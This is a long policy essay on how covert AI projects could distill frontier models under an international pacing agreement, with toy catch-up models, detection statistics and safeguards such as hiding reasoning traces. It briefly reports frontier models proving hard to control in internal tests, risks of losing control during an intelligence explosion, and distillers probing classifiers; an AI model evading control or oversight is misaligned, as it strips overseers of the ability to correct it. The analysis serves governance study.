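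Getting caught would harm a covert project far more than it would a company. A company would lose some accounts and get bad publicity. Investigators who traced a covert project's accounts would try to find out where the answers were going, and they might discover an undeclared data center. This is a realistic danger, since Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

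Commercial distillation could help hide a covert project. If many companies were copying the same model, the project's requests would be a small part of the suspicious traffic, and an investigator might mistake the project for another commercial copier. An agreement that ended most commercial distillation would therefore make a covert project easier to spot.

### Getting the answers second-hand

The project can also avoid contact with the teacher's owner by distilling from an open-weight model that another company has trained on the teacher's answers. The project has to generate the text on its own chips, but no outside company has a record of its questions.

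A covert project could train a fairly good reasoning model on OpenThoughts 3, a dataset anyone can download, without querying any model itself. The dataset is larger than the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens in an estimate cited by CNAS.

Companies also lawfully use outputs from models that may themselves have been trained on another model's answers. Thinking Machines, an American developer, has used outputs from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as American agencies claim, Thinking Machines may have acquired some of Claude's abilities without taking them from Anthropic.

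State bodies can get distilled models from suppliers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and finds that the military is buying models that developers either trained on American chips or distilled from American models. A covert project with state backing could also buy such models, and its supplier wouldn't have to know what they were for.

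With second-hand answers, each copy adds its own transfer gap, and a copy of a copy may be a generation out of date. That delay is a serious disadvantage in today's market. It would matter much less during a pause, because the best declared models would stay at the same level while open-weight developers caught up. Unless the agreement also restricted open releases, a covert project could wait for a good copy to appear.

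### Whether the gains compound

CNAS argues that the benefits of distillation compound, since a better model's outputs can improve the training data for its successor. A better model may also speed up research directly. MiniMax, for example, says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

Outsiders can't easily judge the size of this effect because, as Toner points out, companies decide for themselves what to share about how quickly AI is advancing. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not transformative, and expected that to change within a few years.

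A covert project would probably benefit less than the leading companies, which can use their strongest models before anyone else and have plenty of chips to run them on. The covert project would have few chips and a weaker copy of a model its rivals had already released.

A covert project would also need people. Developers are trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, but humans remain important, according to Scher, who expects this to change substantially within several years. A project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research by itself, and only chips after that.

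A student model that helped with engineering would be valuable to a covert project, which can't recruit openly. But a student is unlikely to be more inventive than its teacher, and the project would most need new methods after passing the teacher's level, when it would have no stronger model to copy.

Gan's model can show how much depends on compounding. It measures capability on a scale *F*, from 0 for a model that automates machine learning engineering to 1 for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research at the top of the scale is ten times as fast as at the bottom with the same compute, and that quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. For a project that gets no outside help, monthly progress is then

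dF/dt = b × 10^F × √c

Here *c* is the project's research compute as a share of what the leader has at the start, and *b* is about 0.0123. If *c* never changes, the time needed to get from a starting level *F₀* to the top is

months = (10^(−F₀) − 0.1) / (2.3 × b × √c)

A covert project with a twentieth of the leader's research compute would need almost 12 years if it started from 0. If it first distilled a deployed model at 0.5, the middle of the scale, and fully matched it, it would need less than 3 years. If a transfer gap left it at 0.4 instead, it would need about one more year.

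Distillation therefore saves about three-quarters of the time in this example, by skipping the half of the scale where research is slowest. Without compounding, research would go at the same speed at every level, and skipping half the scale would still save half the time. The share of compute is an illustration, and Gan assumed the tenfold speed-up rather than measuring it.

In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but would need only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader.

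Running AI systems as researchers also takes up chips that the project could otherwise use for training and experiments. Epoch AI expects AI-assisted research to widen the gap between companies, because those with the most compute can run the most AI researchers. An agreement could stop declared projects from using their chips to run AI researchers, but a covert project would continue to do so.

How much a covert project would gain depends on what limits AI research, which is still in dispute. If skilled work is the main limit, a few hundred thousand chips running copies of a good student model would amount to a very large research staff. If experiments are the main limit, most of those copies would be waiting for chips to run experiments on.

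## What this means for the pace of legitimate development

A declared project that slows down gives a faster covert project time to overtake it, but also weaker models to train on. Distillation can therefore be a reason to slow down or to speed up, depending on how fast the covert project could move alone.

### A model of two projects

What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, on a capability scale with arbitrary units. Let *O*(*t*) be the level of the declared project's best deployed model after *t* years. The covert project starts at *C₀* and gains *r* units a year from its own research. It can also distill, which takes *d* years and produces a student *g* units below its teacher (*g* is the transfer gap). A student finished at time *s* therefore starts at *O*(*s* − *d*) − *g*, and the covert project's own research improves it from then on. At time *t*, the covert project has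 the best level it could have reached with or without distillation:

C(t) = max{ C₀ + rt, maxₛ [ O(s − d) − g + r(t − s) ] }

Here *s* can be any time from *d*, when the first student is ready, up to *t*. In both cases below, distillation takes half a year and leaves a gap of half a unit.

### If the covert project is faster

Suppose the declared project starts at 2 and gains 0.2 units a year, while the covert project starts at 0 and gains 0.4. Without distillation, the covert project narrows the gap by 0.2 units a year and overtakes the declared project after 10 years.

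With distillation, the covert project copies the first deployed model immediately and has a student at level 1.5 after half a year. The declared project is then at 2.1, so the covert project needs another three years to close the gap of 0.6 units. It overtakes the declared project after 3.5 years in total. Copying later models wouldn't help, because the covert project's own student improves faster than they do.

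If *v* is the declared project's yearly gain, the covert project overtakes after

T = (g + rd) / (r − v)

This formula doesn't include the original lead. If the declared project started 4 units ahead instead of 2, a covert project without distillation would need 20 years to overtake it, but one that used distillation would still need only 3.5 years. In reality, a bigger lead would probably keep the declared project ahead somewhat longer, because a weak student may not be able to learn everything from a much stronger teacher's answers.

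In this case, slowing down shortens the declared project's lead. The lead lasts 7 years if the project advances at 0.3 units a year, but only 2.3 years at 0.1. The covert project reaches the same level at the same time whatever the declared project does, because it copied only the model available at the start.

### If the covert project is slower

Now suppose both projects start at 0, and the covert project gains 0.1 units a year while the declared project gains 0.5. The covert project can't overtake while these rates hold. But level 3 might be dangerous no matter who reaches it, for example because an AI at that level can do AI research without people. The table shows when the covert project reaches level 3, and what happens if an agreement caps the capability of declared models.

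| Situation | Covert project reaches level 3 after | Covert project takes the lead after |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation, no ceiling | 30 years | never |
| Distillation, no ceiling | 7.5 years | never |
| Distillation, ceiling at level 2 | 19.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Distillation, ceiling at level 1 | 27.5 years | 7.5 years |

Without a ceiling, the covert project stays a year and a half behind the declared one. With a ceiling at level 2, the best teacher appears in year 4, the student reaches level 1.5 half a year later, and the covert project then needs 15 years of its own research to reach level 3. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 2 lets the covert project reach level 3 eight years sooner, because it waits two more years for a better teacher but needs ten fewer years of research.

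With a low ceiling, the covert project therefore reaches a dangerous level later but takes the lead sooner. The declared projects need to stay ahead if a covert project is dangerous mainly because it could dominate everyone else, but who is ahead matters less if any project at level 3 could lose control of its AI.

### Which assumptions drive the results

| Change | Faster covert project overtakes after | Slower covert project, with a ceiling at 2, reaches level 3 after |
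|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 19.5 years |
| Transfer gap of 1 instead of 0.5 | 6 years | 24.5 years |
| Distillation takes a year instead of half a year | 4.5 years | 20 years |
| Covert project's own speed 50 percent higher | 2 years | 14.5 years |
| Declared project's pace halved | 2.3 years | 23.5 years |

The covert project's own speed has a large effect in both cases. The transfer gap matters a lot when that speed is low, because the project has to close the gap with its own research. At 0.1 units a year, every extra tenth of a unit in the gap delays the project by a year. Slower distillation, by contrast, delays it only by the extra time distillation takes.

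The assumption that the covert project's speed never changes is probably the least realistic, because a better student might speed up the project's research. With the ceiling at 2, if reaching level 1.5 doubled the project's speed, it would get to level 3 after 12 years instead of 19.5.

The speed could also fall. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people, grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If so, a covert project that couldn't add to its hidden chips would make little progress. But their model rules out runaway progress from software alone, which a covert project with AI researchers would be hoping for.

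The size of the transfer gap is also uncertain. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning rather than from distilled data. If so, a student model might start out much less capable than its teacher.

### A slower frontier slows its followers

The case for slowing legitimate development rests on covert projects' dependence on declared models. A covert project that gets most of its ability from those models can't advance much faster than they do. In the slow case without a ceiling, halving the declared project's pace delays the covert project's arrival at level 3 from 7.5 years to 14.5.

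MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model and Z.AI's reported delay somewhat support this argument. But Beren suspects that Chinese developers distill mainly because hiring experts is slow and expensive, and he thinks China has enough experts to produce replacement data if necessary. If he is right, slowing the frontier might raise the followers' costs without slowing them much.

Slowing down also does nothing about models that are already public. A covert project may have stored millions of their answers, and it keeps whatever its student model has learned from them.

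*O*(*t*) represents the best model that anyone deploys, so if one company slows down and its competitors don't, a covert project can switch teachers. The slowdown then affects that company's own position but hardly changes the covert project's. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agreement that covers all the leading developers than for a company acting alone.

### A lead buys time only if it doesn't leak

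Many people instead want the more careful side to build a lead and use it to work on safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, presents two scenarios for competition between the United States and China. In one, the United States restricts China's access to chips and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Chinese developers keep their access to American chips and models and stay a few months behind.

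Anthropic argues that a close race weakens safety because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to impose rules for fear of losing their position. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the year before. An American government test found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

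Pressure plausibly affects safety, but a lead only gives developers the opportunity to be careful. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so the leaders haven't yet used it to slow down. Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies time to set rules and more influence over safety in China. Whether companies would also use the lead to delay risky research is a separate question.

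The model shows how much distillation reduces the time available. Suppose the leader is 2 units ahead and stops, while the follower gains 0.4 a year. Without distillation, the leader can wait 5 years before the follower catches up. With distillation, the follower catches up after

d + g / r

years, which is 1.75 in this example. The leader's head start again disappears from the formula. What protects it is the transfer gap and the follower's lack of speed, so a leader that plans to use its lead for safety has to stop the lead from leaking first. It could also keep its best models internal, since *O*(*t*) counts only what it deploys.

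The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) wants to extend the American lead so that the government has more time to deal with the risks of automated AI research. It recommends that several agencies help companies counter distillation. It estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier.

IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to widely deploy models comparable to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, by the end of 2026. That left the United States only about four months to strengthen its defenses. IFP based this forecast on the historical lag, which reflects chips, research and published methods as well as distillation. Stopping distillation alone therefore might not lengthen the lag from eight months to the 12 to 24 that Anthropic hopes for, which Anthropic says also depends on closing the gaps in chip controls.

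Both organizations are mainly concerned with companies that compete openly. Under an agreement that lasts a decade or more, a lead of one or two years would protect declared projects much less against a covert one, because they might have to stop advancing for longer than their lead lasts.

### Why Plan A doesn't go as slowly as possible

Plan A slows the declared projects but does not stop them. *Introducing Plan A* describes the aim as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety, and gives several reasons not to go slower.

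The biggest risk is that the agreement collapses. The American–Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended New START over Ukraine in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an agreement achieved nothing before it collapsed, the parties would be roughly where they began.

Going slowly also gives a covert project time to catch up without help, even if that takes more than a decade with 1.5 percent of the world's compute. Better chips and algorithms will reduce the hardware needed for training over that time. A model that needs a data center the size of a city today might eventually need only a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't find every project that small. Finally, a long delay prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered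 pandemics.

In its follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. The sixfold figure helps to test the estimate of more than a decade.

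A covert project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute has about 67 times less than the whole world. If the rule holds over that range, the project's intelligence explosion would be about 26 times slower, or between 10 and 44 times slower at the ends of the interval. An explosion that took one year with all the world's chips would take the project 26 years. But if quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed, as in Gan's economic model, it would take about 8 years. Whether a decade is a safe margin therefore depends heavily on how much extra compute speeds up research, which nobody has measured well.

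Distillation complicates the case for moving faster. Plan A's declared projects hurry partly to finish before a covert project catches up, but the models they deploy along the way help that project catch up. In the slow case, raising the ceiling from 1 to 2 shortens the declared projects' margin by eight years.

Allowing declared projects to move from level 1 to level 2 may still be worthwhile. Suppose they need 10 years to solve their safety problems with level 2 models, but 30 years with level 1 models. They would finish nine and a half years before the covert project reaches level 3 if the ceiling is level 2, but two and a half years too late if it is level 1. The case for moving on therefore depends both on how much the better models speed up safety work and on how long a covert project would take.

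The declared projects could also do the safety work with models they don't deploy publicly. This would let them benefit from the stronger models without exposing those models to distillation. Plan A instead makes its models available to people worldwide, which allows more leakage but spreads the benefits more widely.

### Growing through chips instead of methods

Plan A favors improving models by training them with more computing power, while governments hold back new methods. One reason is that a covert project can also use a better algorithm once it is public, whereas the declared projects' chips stay in inspected data centers.

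In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model acquire new abilities after deployment. The method would be very valuable, but it would also help any covert project and make safety testing before release less useful. The American president and Xi Jinping argue about the method and eventually agree to ban it.

Distillation weakens this preference because a model's outputs can pass on some of the capability that the chips made possible. The models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, for example, benefited from its expensive reinforcement learning without repeating it.

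How much ability would pass to a covert project is uncertain. If a declared model is better mainly because it is much larger, a student small enough to run on hidden chips may not be able to absorb all of its ability. A larger student can absorb more, but the covert project then needs more chips to run it. Improving declared models by using more computing power might therefore widen the gap in ability between them and their students, although no experiment has tested this with models as large as those in Plan A.

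One safety advantage of computing power is that developers with enough chips can use large models that reason in readable text, so people can check what the models are doing. Smaller, more efficient models might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. But readable reasoning is also among the best material for training a student model, so developers would have to show it to inspectors without also showing it to customers.

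If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold, in line with Epoch AI's guess, 1.5 percent of the world's compute would do the work of 7.5 percent. By the AI Futures Project's rule, the covert project would then be about 7.5 times slower than the whole world, instead of 26 times. That would seriously reduce the margin, though only up to the ceiling.

Improving the declared model through better methods leaks more, because the covert project may learn the methods as well as use the model as a teacher. Distillation raises the covert project's level once, but a leaked method can raise its speed for years. In the slow case with the ceiling at 2, methods that doubled the covert project's speed from the start would let it reach level 3 after 12 years instead of 19.5.

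Plan A's preference therefore still makes sense if the main concern is leakage to covert projects, but it offers less protection than the contrast between chips and methods suggests. The AI Futures Project also wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research, which would make a student distilled from them less useful for speeding up a covert project. It still lists better ways to bound the gains from distillation among its open research questions.

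### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Accumulating chips creates a different danger, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson. He compares the chips to dry wood stacked inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement breaks down, the declared projects can redirect all of that computing power to AI research.

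He uses an estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The six-fold figure from the AI Futures Project's later post would make the speed-up larger, about 36 times in 2033 and 1,300 times in 2040.

These numbers may be too high. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. More chips won't shorten an experiment that takes a week to produce results. Another argues that today's models learn difficult new skills only when developers retrain them, which is much slower than generating ideas. A year of progress in a single day therefore seems unlikely, but the breakdown could still be dangerously fast if it took a few months instead of a year.

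New methods also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may study algorithms but must publish their findings, and governments decide which algorithms companies may use. Anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use the forbidden ones, as could a covert project if its hidden chips could run them.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within reach of the other side. Chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival government. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers.

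Davidson doubts that this would work. The other side might need days to detect the violation, and the cheater could meanwhile copy its models to a safe place. Retaliation would also be extremely expensive, because it would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could here stop a country from punishing a violation, since the cheater would destroy its data centers in return.

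His alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could still add chips later if this turned out to be unsafe, but getting rid of existing data centers would be very difficult. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans toward starting with software.

He acknowledges that software is more likely to leak to covert projects, and suggests that companies could improve their information security, favor algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute, and design software that runs badly on other projects' hardware.

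Distillation gets around all three remedies, because a distiller copies what a model can do rather than how its developer built it. An algorithm that works only in a giant data center can still produce a teacher model whose answers fit on a covert project's disks. The remedies would keep leaked methods from speeding up the covert project, but they would do little to limit the level of capability it could copy.

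If a covert project hides 1.5 percent of the world's chips in 2030 and everyone else's supply grows a hundredfold under Plan A, the project's share falls to about 0.015 percent by 2033. Under a freeze, its share stays at 1.5 percent. Plan A therefore does better at keeping a covert project from dominating others. But the hidden chips can still do as much research as before, so the smaller share is less reassuring if the worry is that the project reaches a dangerous level at all.

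### The debate on pacing in 2026

These questions became more urgent in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies were close to automating AI research and that doing so would create serious risks.

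The letter didn't ask for an immediate pause, and many of its signers don't want progress to be slow. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate, quotes one signer, the policy writer Dean Ball, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. He and others fear that without one, progress will explode once AI does the research. The economist Samuel Hammond, for example, expects that improvements that now take three to six months will then arrive at least every 24 hours.

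Pacing in this sense would make the leaders slower than they could be, but not necessarily slower than their followers. If the leaders still move faster than a rival could alone, the rival remains in the slow case and can't overtake them by distilling. It can still follow closely, though, and would reach each dangerous level soon after the leaders deployed a model at that level.

IFP proposes that experts identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research, defenses or the wider use of existing AI.

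Serving more customers with the same model needn't help distillers much, because they can already get enough answers from a model that anyone can use. The main effect would be to make suspicious traffic harder to spot. If a company responded to pacing by deploying its stronger internal models, it would help distillers much more, because they would have better teachers.

Others want to go further than the letter. Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, citing the loss of control over models in recent incidents. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that a company should stop its frontier capabilities research even if no others did, because the danger was now great enough and stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but had become less confident that Irving was wrong.

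A company that followed Irving's advice would stop producing better teachers. But this would hardly affect distillers as long as other companies kept deploying better models, so the main benefit would have to come from persuading competitors to stop as well.

Hammond would start with an agreement among American companies, which would need limited exemptions from competition law, and leave the question of China until later. That order may be politically realistic, but if the companies keep selling access to their models, Chinese developers could distill them without being bound to the agreed pace. Those developers would be in the same position as the model's covert project, except that they would compete openly. Distillation would shorten the time before they took the lead if they could then advance faster on their own than the American companies had agreed to go. Otherwise, the American companies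 could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead.

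## Limiting who can use the models and what they reveal

A company can make distillation harder without slowing its research by restricting who uses its models and how much of the models' work those users see. Commercial providers already do this to some extent, and a declared project could too. Stricter measures stop more distillation, but they also take more away from honest customers, outside researchers and the public.

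### Finding distillers among ordinary customers

The mildest approach is to sell access to almost anyone and search the traffic for distillers. A single request is rarely enough to identify one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers might write that, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers, which are AI systems that sort requests by type, and tools that look for coordination between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in matching patterns.

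The provider has to store traffic to find such patterns. By default, customers of Anthropic's most capable models must let the company keep their data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is a problem for a customer that has promised its own clients not to leave copies of their data elsewhere. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which the records stay on the customer's systems and automated monitoring runs there.

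A harder problem is that distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It flags 990 of the distillers' accounts, but also 1 percent of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 9,990. About 91 percent of the flagged accounts are therefore honest. In general, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to distillers is

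share = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where *π* is the proportion of all accounts that belong to distillers, *s* is the chance that the detector flags a distiller, and *f* is the chance that it flags an honest customer. Here *π* is 0.001, so *f* would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent before even half of the flags were right. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how much repeated tuning it takes to stop a classifier from firing on harmless requests without letting harmful ones through.

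A second check helps a great deal. For example, the provider might also look for payment details shared between accounts and find them for 80 percent of distillers but only 0.5 percent of honest customers.

| | Distillers' accounts | Honest accounts | Share that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged by the first check | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Flagged by both checks | 792 | 50 | 6% |

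This leaves 208 distillers' accounts in operation. At 26 exchanges a day each, the average in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, they could still generate about 160,000 exchanges a month, roughly as many as Anthropic counted in DeepSeek's entire campaign. Resellers also open a new account whenever the provider bans an old one.

The table's figures hold only if honest customers who fail the first check are no more likely than others to fail the second, which is doubtful. A software company that runs the same batch of tests from several accounts could easily fail both. Something like this may have happened in November 2026, when an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models, and suspected that the automated tests it ran whenever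 it changed its AI settings had prompted the accusation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) notes that the poster published no evidence and that Anthropic had not commented. Even if the account is false, it's hard to see how a company could prove in a day that it isn't training a model.

False alarms do less damage if the provider responds more gently. When a classifier suspects distillation in Claude Fable 5, the app passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus and tells the user. On the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has set up a fallback. In Fable 5's system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized the classifiers' coverage over their precision so it could launch sooner. Falling back to a weaker model also helps distillers, because a model such as Opus may still be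 a good teacher.

Telling users about a safeguard also lets distillers test which prompts get past it. Anthropic gave this reason for initially hiding a related safeguard, which weakened Fable's help with building frontier models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which also says that invisible safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers were furious anyway. The company apologized and made the safeguard visible. Lambert, who builds open models, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. A provider that secretly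 gave suspected distillers worse answers would face the same complaint from every honest customer who wondered whether they were suspected.

### Identity checks and volume limits

Providers can also verify their customers' identities. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. In June it announced that it might ask some users for a selfie and a passport or driver's license. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Users had already criticized Persona, the company that does the checks, for how long it keeps data.

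OpenAI requires organizations that use its API to verify a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The rule targets people who stockpile accounts and resell them, but it also ties honest developers' identities to their usage records.

Identity checks make volume limits more useful. A limit per account would hardly have affected the campaign attributed to Alibaba, because each account sent so little. If a provider instead limited each verified customer to 1,000 exchanges a day, a campaign of 640,000 exchanges a day would need 640 verified customers and, under a rule like OpenAI's, 640 identity documents. But a small software team running several AI agents could also reach that limit on an ordinary day, so the provider would have to make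 exceptions, and distillers would apply for them.

These measures probably work better against companies than against the covert government projects that an agreement would need to prevent. A company has to find hundreds of people willing to let it use their names, whereas a government can issue passports and set up as many genuine companies as it needs. Laws might later require providers to verify their customers, but governments would still issue the identity documents.

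### Regional bans and shared warnings

Anthropic's ban on commercial access to Claude from China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The campaigns showed that such a ban mostly changes how distillers connect. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. The ban may have helped create this cover, since ordinary Chinese programmers who want Claude also have to use resellers.

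A regional ban would be hard to reconcile with an agreement like the one in Plan A, which lets people worldwide use the permitted models, partly so that every country benefits. A covert project inside a member country would have the same access as everyone else there.

Companies can also warn each other. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Since distillers often use several teachers, one company's discovery can help others find distillers' accounts on their own services. But shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If three providers all act on the first detector in the table, most of the customers who lose access to all three will be honest, and they'll have no comparable service left to use. Shared warnings are safer if each provider treats them as a reason to investigate an account, not to close it.

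No amount of sharing helps with open-weight models, since their developers never see the requests.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can give every customer less to train on instead of blocking distillers. Providers usually do this by hiding the reasoning trace or showing only a summary of it.

Distillers try to get the model's reasoning anyway, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three ways they do it. A distiller can ask the model to write out its reasoning while solving a hard problem. It can submit some reasoning and ask the model to criticize and improve it. Or it can ask the model to grade an answer and explain in full how it graded, including its criteria and how it weighs them. The Forum points out that all three have harmless uses. For example, a teacher might make a similar request to see where a student's proof went wrong.

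In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), says that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning and that the figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

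That is a large reduction, and it fits the report that safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's model. But it can only cover the distillation that Anthropic knows about, and the remaining data may still be useful. If the campaign attributed to Alibaba yielded 288 to 720 billion tokens, a cut of 90 to 99 percent would leave about 3 to 72 billion. OpenThoughts 3, a dataset of about 10 billion tokens, was enough to make a small model much better at mathematics. Some research also suggests that a student model can learn a good deal from partial traces.

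Before these results, Lambert had guessed that companies could completely protect their models only by making them much less intelligent. He thought reasoning models' tendency to write out their reasoning was too deep to train away without that loss. The October announcement counts somewhat against his guess. Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month later and beat Fable 5.1 on every test for which Anthropic published both scores. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how well it would have done without the safeguards, and a 99 percent cut is still short of the complete protection Lambert had in mind.

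Hiding the reasoning also prevents outside researchers from searching the traces for signs that the model is deceiving its users. This drawback matters more if the declared projects are slowing down for safety. A declared project could show the traces only to vetted researchers, but then it has to decide whom to trust.

### Release to selected customers

Anthropic made that decision for a whole model in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a consortium of technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports. It did this to let defenders fix software before attackers could use a similar model against it, not to prevent distillation. But a provider with a few hundred known customers can watch each of them closely, so a sudden rise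 in requests for worked solutions would stand out.

Less than three months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the version for vetted customers, but with additional safeguards. In September, OpenAI similarly released its Astra model broadly but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

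This kind of release protects particular abilities but does little to protect general ones. On a test of scientific research by agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. A covert project that wanted a better programmer or mathematician would lose almost nothing by distilling from Fable instead of Mythos, if it got past the distillation classifier.

Delaying wider release can keep a slow covert project further behind. In the earlier example with a slow covert project and no ceiling, the project stayed a year and a half behind the best deployed model. If every new model were available only to selected customers for its first three months, and none of them leaked its answers, the gap would be a year and nine months. Delaying later models by three months has no effect on a covert project that is already faster on its own, because that project copies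 only the first model.

Vetting can also fail. VKTR, a business technology site, ran a headline that an unauthorized group had reportedly accessed Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. The risk presumably grows with the number of customers, and Anthropic has extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. A company with legitimate access could also employ someone working for a covert project.

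The investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules about who gets access instead of case-by-case decisions, since it's hard to build a business on a model that the government or its developer may withhold. Large, well-known organizations will tend to pass vetting more easily than small ones, whatever their intentions.

### Keeping models internal

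The strictest measure is to deploy a model only inside the company that developed it. If no outsider can send it questions, a covert project can't distill from it through an API.

Companies already keep some models internal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that its staff used heavily for programming, agents and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest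 models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

Their concern was loss of control, but the policy would also have a large effect on distillation. In the slow example, suppose the declared project stops deploying anything above level 1 but keeps improving its models internally. The covert project then reaches level 3 after 27.5 years instead of 7.5. A ceiling at level 1 would cause the same delay, but under this policy the declared project keeps its lead. No other measure the provider can take is nearly as effective. The policy doesn't help with models that are already public, so its value depends on starting it before models at dangerous levels are released.

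The company could keep some customers by continuing to sell older models. Some people Mills spoke to also suggested offering products for business, science or mathematics that use the stronger model without giving customers direct access to it. These products would still release some of the model's outputs, but a customer who receives a finished proof has only one example, without the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek trained R1's student models on about 600,000 reasoning examples. Such products become more like an ordinary API as customers get more freedom to choose the questions.

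Even so, holding back the stronger model would lose the company revenue and deny everyone else the model's benefits, including help defending software against models that others might build. Competitors could take the lost sales, and if one of them deployed a comparable model, distillers could use that model as a teacher instead.

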